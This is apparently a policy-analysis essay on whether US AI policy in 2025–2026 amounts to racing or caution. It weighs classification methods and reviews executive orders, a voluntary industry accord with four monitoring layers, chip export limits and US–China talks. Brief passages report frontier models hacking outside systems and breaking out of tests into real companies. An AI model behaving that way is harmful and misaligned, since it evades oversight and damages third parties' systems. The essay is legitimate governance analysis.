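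The other assumption is that racing and caution are the only motives. Suppose a government might instead be serving the commercial interests of its AI industry, and the observer starts by giving each of the three motives an equal probability. Companies dislike paying for strict security and losing sales to export rules, so she thinks a government with a commercial motive is only 50% likely to adopt each dual-serving policy. But companies like quick releases as much as racers do, so she gives the decision to release quickly the same 60% probability under a commercial motive as under a racing one.

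| | Racing | Caution | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the one decision only | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| After the four policies only | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| After all five | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The quick-release decision is still strong evidence against caution, but it no longer points only to racing. The four dual-serving policies barely distinguish racing from caution, but they help rule out commerce. An observer therefore needs both kinds of evidence to tell whether a government is racing.

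Public statements are a poor way to tell racing motives from commercial ones, because a company would probably appeal to national security or global competition whether it feared China or regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes what companies told the government when it was preparing the AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that would strengthen national security, and Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

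The method's weakness is that nobody has measured the probabilities. An observer who thought each of the four policies 70% likely under racing and 80% likely under caution would conclude from the same facts that the chance of racing was 37%. The calculation is still worth doing because people have to state the numbers on which they disagree. It works best for decisions by one person or a small group. The 42 members who voted for the Chip Security Act in committee may have had a dozen different motives, so the committee as a whole may have had no single aim.

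### By expected effect

Someone worried about catastrophe may not care what officials intended if the policy works. Differential technological development, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, suits this attitude. He argued that societies can rarely stop a technology, so they should try to slow dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) describes three sorts of protective technology. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies shield people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

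To classify a policy this way, an analyst must forecast how much it will speed up dangerous capabilities and how much it will speed up protections. Suppose that AI able to shut down power grids is 24 months away and the means to defend the grids are 30 months away, so attackers will have the advantage for six months. Giving grid companies early use of the best models looks like racing, but it might make people safer by bringing the attack forward to month 20 and the defence to month 22, which leaves only two dangerous months. Slowing all AI research looks like caution, but it might delay the attack to month 27 and the defence to month 36, which would put people in more danger by extending the attackers' advantage to nine months.

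The figures could easily support the opposite conclusion. If slower research gave the companies that run the grids more time for ordinary repairs that need no AI, a general slowdown might help the defence more than anything else. This method addresses the most important question, but its main weakness is that the people best placed to answer that question disagree.

A rival's response makes the answer harder still. Suppose that export limits would delay China's most dangerous AI by 12 months if Beijing did nothing, but would bring it forward by 6 months if Beijing responded with a crash programme. If *p* is the chance of a crash programme, the expected delay in months is

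12 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 12 − 18*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below two-thirds. An analyst who puts *p* at 50% expects a delay of 3 months and can call the limits cautious. An analyst who puts it at 80% expects the limits to bring the danger forward by 2.4 months. The two could agree on what the rule says and which chips it covers, and still classify it differently.

An analyst also has to decide what would happen without the policy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The bill would be a step towards caution compared with no regulation, but Bullock thinks it is a step back from the state laws it would replace. Someone who expected Congress or the courts to remove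 those laws anyway could accept all his reasoning and still support the bill.

### By design

An analyst who classifies a policy by its design looks at the settings that determine its category, such as whether a bad test result can delay a release. The analyst needs a list of these settings and how officials set each one, but doesn't need a forecast or a theory of anyone's motives.

Military strategists have faced a similar problem. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn and everyone ends up worse off. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful country can build fortresses instead of tanks, and its neighbours will see that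 it isn't planning an invasion.

A weapon's design does not always show whether it serves attack or defence. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they are used only when enemy planes arrive, yet they can also support an attack. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Lab security is ambiguous in the same way. Locks and guards threaten nobody directly, but if they protect a project to build superintelligence, they help it go ahead, as the missiles helped the Egyptian army advance. Katzke and Futerman's worry about a rival striking first is essentially Jervis's security dilemma applied to data centres.

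A policy's settings are often easier to classify than the whole policy, because one detail can change what the policy is for without changing its name. A chip that only reports its rough location is defensive, but if it has a remote off switch, it can also be used against its buyer. Government testers strengthen defences when they report every flaw they find, but if they keep some flaws for their government's spies, they are also preparing attacks.

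This is also why a policy's design is useful evidence of motive. A government can show that it is cautious by choosing a setting that a racing government would refuse, much as Jervis's peaceful country shows its intentions by building fortresses. In the odds calculation, choosing a deciding setting is like the decision that was 60% likely under one motive and 10% likely under the other, while adopting the policy is like one of the four decisions that hardly moved the odds.

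Classifying a policy by its design can also mislead. Officials may not have fixed the settings yet, as with the methods allowed under the Chip Security Act, or may keep them secret. A setting can also seem cautious but have little effect, as when a power to block dangerous models has a threshold so high that no model reaches it. And a policy can combine cautious and incautious settings, as when a lab adopts level-five security early but shuts out independent evaluators. An analyst then has to decide which matters more, and that judgment will be as open to dispute as the weights in the scoring rubric.

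### The four tools compared

The table applies all four methods to each tool, with export limits and domestic thresholds in separate rows because they affect different people. The wording column gives Carvão and colleagues' scores for a document closely related to each tool. The first three rows use the AI Action Plan's sections on protecting AI companies' work, evaluating frontier models and enforcing export controls. The other two rows use the AI Overwatch Act and SB 53.

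| Tool | Wording (national security / safety) | Motive | Expected effect | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | 58 / 47 | Weak evidence of either aim | Protective, unless it provokes an attack | Caution if strict rules start early and outsiders can inspect |
| Testing | 54 / 46 | Weak evidence of either aim | Protective if somebody acts on the results | Caution if a bad result can delay a release, otherwise racing |
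| Location verification | 55 / 44 | Weak evidence of either aim, some against commerce | Depends on smugglers and on China | Racing if it covers only exports |
| Export limits | 53 / 44 | Slight evidence of racing, more against commerce | Depends on China | Racing if they bind only the rival |
| Domestic thresholds | 51 / 55 | Evidence of caution | Small if developers only have to report | Caution if they restrict training |

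The first four rows look almost identical when classified by wording, because their sponsors all wrote about national security. Only the domestic threshold scores higher on safety, and that result is fragile. The researchers' documents include SB 53 twice, with safety scores of 55 and 44, perhaps because the researchers scored different parts of it. The law also plans a public computing cluster, which has more to do with industrial policy.

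The effect column depends most on outside events, and a change in Beijing could quickly reverse two of its entries. Every entry in the design column is conditional, but an analyst can check the conditions by reading the rules, at least when the rules are public. Design is therefore usually the best place to start when classifying a single policy. But it can't replace a judgement about effects, because a carefully designed export limit may still fail.

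### Schemes with more than one scale

All these methods can place a policy on a line from racing to caution. Strict lab security serves both aims and selling advanced chips to a rival for revenue serves neither, but both would end up near the middle of the line. Giving each policy separate scores for racing and caution would distinguish them, because lab security would score high on both and the chip sale low on both.

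*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts policies under three headings instead of along a line. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data, so the three come from different parts of the debate. Under deterrence, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at seizing AI dominance, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness means strengthening the economy and the armed forces, for instance by making more chips at home.

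This scheme separates two kinds of racing that a single line groups together. A country may try to stay competitive, but its rivals will sabotage a bid for outright dominance. The scheme also sorts policies by whom they are meant to stop. Chip tracking that keeps hardware from terrorists is nonproliferation, while chip tracking that slows ordinary Chinese companies is more about competitiveness. Most of the four tools still fit under two headings, so the scheme describes the overlap better but doesn't remove it. Domestic thresholds fit awkwardly, since a rule that makes American labs report their safety tests is neither deterrence nor competitiveness and only partly nonproliferation.

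The headings can also conflict. Deterrence works only if rivals can see what a project is doing and could disrupt it. A lab with level-five security would be much harder to watch, so good nonproliferation could weaken deterrence unless rivals had an agreed way to inspect each other. A government that classified lab security only as racing or cautious might miss this conflict.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use two scales other than racing and caution. The first measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The second measures how seriously they take bottlenecks, the slow human processes that delay the effects of a new capability. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years.

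Many AI executives are high on the first scale and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, since these critics see slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. Committed supporters of racing and caution can therefore share a corner, because they agree that capabilities decide everything, even though they disagree about whether to speed them up. People in the opposite corner treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues prefer the corner that is high on both scales, and have just founded a research organisation based on that position. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

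The chart classifies people's outlooks better than it classifies policies. Someone in any corner could support chip tracking, and its position on the chart would not show whether a test result should be able to stop a release. But the chart does show that lab security, chip tracking and compute limits all try to control who has powerful AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences beyond nonproliferation and making the models themselves safe. Hendrycks and his co-authors are betting that governments can keep the most dangerous models scarce, at least among terrorists. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the most valuable part of any of these policies may be the head start that a testing scheme can give defenders, which the labels barely reflect.

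## Whether US policy as a whole can be called racing or cautious

An analyst can classify a single policy by reading its rules. But most federal AI policies would suit either racing or caution, so better evidence of the government's overall direction comes from a few occasions since January 2025 when officials had to trade off speed, safety and money against one another.

### Deregulation in 2025

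When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he ended developers' duty to tell the government about large training runs, safety tests and security. Writing these reports takes a lab little time, so abolishing them can't have sped up American AI development much. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The revocation is better evidence that he disliked regulation than that he had weighed regulation against China's progress. Three days after the revocation, though, a second order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for a plan to achieve this.

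That plan, the AI Action Plan, was published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. It opens by describing a race for global dominance and argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. On this view, a country wins by having the most widely used technology, whether or not it is the first to build AGI. The plan tells agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funding.

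Much of the rest of the plan would suit a cautious government. The plan calls for research into how models work and how to control them, and for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make it harder to order the parts of a pathogen. Officials would also help labs guard against spies and explore location checks on chips. The plan includes caution where it would hardly delay American developers, and none of these measures could hold back an American model.

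### The cancelled signing

By the spring of 2026, parts of the government seemed to want more oversight. After CAISI signed its three new testing agreements on May 5, Axios ran the headline *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. But not everyone seemed to support the pivot. Axios also mentioned that Collin Burns, who used to work at Anthropic, had reportedly left under pressure after four days as CAISI's director.

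Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but called it off. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he rejected the draft hours before the signing was due, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns.

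The draft was mild, since it was voluntary and, as Tech Policy Press notes, ruled out mandatory licensing. The order Trump signed on June 2 kept both features. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access to new models, and the final order asks for 30. The clearest known difference is therefore 60 days of access that a company could have declined to give. Trump turned down this small, optional delay and gave the lead over China as his reason. Because he explained it himself, this decision is the best evidence for racing from this period.

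He still signed an order twelve days later, though a government that cared only about speed could have dropped the subject. NOTUS reports that officials deliberated for weeks, trying to balance agencies' need to get ahead of disruptive AI against the wish for a light touch with technology companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That overlooks CAISI's earlier tests of unreleased models, but the NSA's classified benchmarks were new.

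### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The occasion was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed that day. The text makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it promises:

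1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks mainly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and tries to prevent models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team confirms that the monitoring works and that somebody corrects the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
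4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers more than Executive Order 14409, which deals with cyber abilities and doesn't mention models that escape control. But the accord is much weaker. The company employs the people in the first two layers and chooses the auditor, and the committee is part of its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no official can use it to fine a company or block a model.

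*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor would make such warnings harder to ignore, but the company would still decide what to do about them.

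Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text suits both because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". This makes the accord the vague kind of incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas warn about.

Trump also signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Edwards says the legal definition stays the same until a president or Congress changes it, so the new term still covers whatever the old one did, probably including spam filters. The order directs the president's science adviser to propose a new definition within 60 days. Renaming the technology doesn't speed up or slow down any developer, though it might affect how other governments see American intentions.

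### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Before the first, in Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted to see whether to open a channel on AI. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) noted that the United States was using export controls to slow China's progress even as its officials increasingly accepted that the two countries might need shared rules. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that China's foreign ministry later confirmed the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The confirmation came in the same week that Trump cancelled the signing.

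On September 24, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi said that both countries should ensure AI stays "always under human control". Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow down, so Xi was not offering to stop.

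The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In its account of the summit, China spoke of continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

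An incident channel serves racing about as well as caution. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles. A government that expects to race for years has good reason to want a way to explain accidents to its rival.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Trump said that both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account repeated the phrase about human control (Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military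 operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. His version covers only large military operations. China's version covers all AI but doesn't explain what human control would require. Neither government gives up much by making promises this loose, so the promises are weak evidence that either has become cautious.

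American policy that week also included costly measures. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent also said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anyone who accepts that argument can describe almost any racing measure as a safety measure.

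### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

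The labs replied on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Most other restraints of 2026 limited who could use a finished model or chip. This request, if the report is right, was for leading American labs to stop a line of research in which they were making rapid progress. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favours careful disclosure but not slower research. A supporter of racing would also worry that Chinese researchers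 might find the same weaknesses while the Americans waited.

The NSA is both a defender and a spy agency, so its motive is hard to judge from outside. A small team working with the NSA could give banks time to replace weak encryption, or it could keep the weaknesses secret for American spies. Either way, the agency would have used its influence to slow research, which a government interested only in racing would be reluctant to do.

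### How well the readings fit

Observers could draw five conclusions from this record: that the United States is racing, that it turned towards caution in 2026, that it follows national security, that it follows commerce, or that it has no single policy. The table gives a judgement of how well each decision fits the first four. The fifth has no column because a government with no single policy could have made any of them.

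| Decision | Racing | Turn to caution | National security | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's order, January 2025 | Well | – | Badly | Well |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Well | – | Well | Well |
| Allowing H200 sales, December 2025 | Badly | – | Badly | Well |
| Cancelled signing, May 2026 | Well | Badly | Badly | Well |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Partly | Well | Well | Partly |
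| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Badly | Well | Well | Badly |
| Industry accord, September 2026 | Well | Partly | Partly | Well |
| Talks with China, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Well | Partly |
| Limits on rented chips, November 2026 | Well | Partly | Well | Badly |
| Cryptography request, December 2026 | Badly | Well | Well | Badly |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, revoking Biden's order fits national security badly because the order required developers to report how they protected their model weights, but someone who thought those reports were useless could mark the revocation differently.

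### Racing

People who think the United States is racing can point to the president's words in May, his refusal in Shenzhen to accept shared rules, and the word "race" in the Action Plan's title. The H200 sales are the decision hardest to reconcile with this view. A racing state tries to slow its competitors, and the Action Plan treats denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of competition and national security. Five months after the plan's release, Trump approved the sale of the H200 to China. Its processing score is nearly seven times that of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there.

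One defence is that the plan measures victory by the size of an ecosystem, so a Chinese company that uses Nvidia's chips counts as a win. But the plan called for exporting American technology to allies and partners, and China is neither. Another defence is that the sales have done little harm so far. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, because China was building up its own chip industry. That may well be true, but Beijing chose to order few chips, and that doesn't show what Washington intended.

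The letter that took Anthropic's models offline also fits racing badly, though less so. Officials meant to keep foreigners from using the models, which racers would also want, and they probably didn't intend to cut off American customers as well.

### A turn towards caution

Between January 2025, when the administration took office, and December 2026, the government gained classified benchmarks, a framework for early access and an incident channel with China. It also showed that it could force a leading model off the market.

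The cancelled signing fits this reading worst, since Trump turned down even an optional delay. Perhaps the administration became cautious only afterwards, in June, but the September accord does not fit that well either. By late September, models had broken out of tests and into real companies, and one of the signatories had asked governments to make security compulsory. That was the easiest moment for a cautious administration to ask Congress for binding rules. Instead, the administration asked the companies to police themselves, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". In the autumn he also turned down cooperation with China on safety and global regulation. The government learned to watch frontier AI more closely in 2026, but it took on almost no new legal power to slow development.

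A defender of this reading could reply that presidents rarely get binding rules through Congress in a few weeks, and that voluntary schemes often come first. The accord mentions future laws, and Amodei, who wants them, took part. Both facts are consistent with binding rules coming later. But this defense is harder to believe because Vance presented the lack of regulation as an achievement.

### National security

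National security could explain why the same government sometimes wants speed and sometimes restraint. An official who fears Chinese cyberattacks may, for that one reason, want the best American models built quickly, kept from foreigners and tested by spies. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire similarly recommends combining narrow talks with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. He thinks Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that this combination is the only way to make AI safe in the long term. Washington did roughly this in November, when it tightened the limits on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi.

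National security can justify nearly any policy, so this reading is testable only if it rules something out. An obvious candidate is the sale of advanced chips to the main military rival. Bessent described the H200 ceiling as a "very firm line" of Trump's. The ceiling does keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Trump had raised it a long way in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government guided by security might sell second-rate chips to a rival to keep it dependent, but would have no obvious reason to take a share of the revenue.

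The cancelled signing is also awkward because it shortened the time security agencies would have to examine a dangerous new model. Labs can keep training during a test, so another 60 days of testing wouldn't obviously have put the lead at risk. That weakens one possible defense of the cancellation, which is that the lead matters more to security than the extra testing.

### Commerce

The chip deals are the best evidence that policy follows commerce, because Nvidia and the Treasury both gain from them, while neither the racing camp nor the cautious camp gets much. The light regulation of AI companies also fits this explanation. Companies escaped the 2023 reporting rules, got a shorter access period in June and signed an accord that nobody can enforce.

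Anyone who defends this reading has to specify whose commerce they mean. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia has wanted looser ones, so the government can't please both. The June letter cost Anthropic, a large American company, 18 days of sales of its best products. But Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration since February, so the letter is consistent with a government that looks after friendly companies and neglects the others.

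The November limits on rented chips are harder to explain. Data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf that lose Chinese tenants will need fewer of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is among the companies closest to the president. AsiaOne reports that the limits came amid spying allegations connected with the company, so leniency may have become embarrassing. Even so, a government with purely commercial motives would have preferred to wait for the embarrassment to pass.

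### No single policy

Parts of the federal government openly disagree with each other. A House committee voted 42–2 to require licenses for chip exports that the president had said he would allow. Officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", but the draft order explicitly forbade one. In November, Bessent had to play down differences he had himself voiced between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, and he insisted that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

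The government has been consistent on one question, which would be unlikely if it had no policy and its decisions depended on who won the argument that week. The May draft, the June order and the September accord came out of different negotiations, and none of them imposed a binding requirement on American developers in general. Officials kept the ban on mandatory licensing when they changed other parts of the order between May and June. The president has also made several of the most important decisions himself, sometimes against his own officials.

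The US government restricts particular companies when something alarms it, and it limits what foreigners can get. Otherwise, American labs may train whatever they like. This is a fairly definite policy on domestic development, and it favours racing. Policy on chip sales to China has not been as consistent.

### Two motives together

In the table, the three decisions that fit national security badly all fit commerce well, and the three that fit commerce badly all fit national security well. The theory that the administration favours business by default and turns to security when officials are frightened explains all ten rows. That is only weak evidence for the theory, because one could explain most decisions by choosing between two motives afterwards.

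Future decisions could test this theory. If business is the default motive, export limits should loosen again once the current alarm about China and Nvidia fades, perhaps in exchange for money. If security has become the stronger motive, Trump can be expected to accept the Senate's ban on Blackwell sales without demanding an exemption. His next meeting with Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, could be an early test, since each side still wants trade concessions from the other.

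Neither motive in this theory is caution as such. When officials restrained AI in 2026, they usually cited an enemy, a foreign user or a cyberattack as the reason. The main exception is the accord's provisions on models that get into systems in unintended ways, and those rely on the companies' own efforts.

### Whether the label matters anyway

One could reply that the label matters even if it is inaccurate, because rivals act on it. If Beijing believes that America is racing, it may race too, and so bring about the race it thought was already under way.

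The trust dilemma from *The Manhattan Trap* shows when this could happen. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. Suppose Beijing puts the chance at 15%, and a year of speeches about winning cuts it to 8%. Beijing would then race because of the speeches. If they had cut the chance from 50% to 40%, Beijing would still hold back. Labels therefore matter most when a rival is already close to giving up on restraint, which may be true of Beijing now.

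A similar argument applies inside the government. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary signed a memorandum ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. It mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a section on system architecture. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) argues that the phrase turns a claim that outsiders can't check into an order that they can't question. That worry is reasonable, but the sentence containing the phrase is an instruction to make software components quick to replace, which the military would probably want in peacetime too.

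China's behaviour suggests that the label has too little influence to support the argument. In July, its embassy complained about "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" in response to three specific bills. Some people support chip controls out of caution, but Beijing showed no sign of finding the controls more acceptable for that reason.

Calls for caution don't reassure Beijing either. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". That is one executive's remark, but it shows how American warnings can give a competitor a reason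 to go faster.

Beijing also uses labels. Its account of the November talks presents China as the country that wants AI under human control, in contrast to an American president who rejects global regulation. This makes China look good without committing it to anything, since nobody has defined human control or offered to inspect Chinese labs. A foreign government that relied on the two accounts alone would class China as cautious and America as racing, even though Chinese labs are trying hard to catch up.

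"Super intelligence" may be the American label most likely to cause a misunderstanding. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that believes superintelligence is close might attack before it arrives. The US government now uses almost the same term for every sort of AI, so a routine announcement about government software could sound like news of a breakthrough. The risk is probably small while both sides use the term in the same way, and the White House says that China has agreed to adopt it. But Chinese intelligence analysts will still have to work out when Americans are using the term for the dangerous kind of AI.

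If the US wanted China to see it as less of a racer, it would do better to make commitments that China could see it keep. For example, the two governments could agree on which incidents each must report over the new channel and how soon. China would then learn more from one prompt, honest US report of an escaped model than from any new label for US policy.
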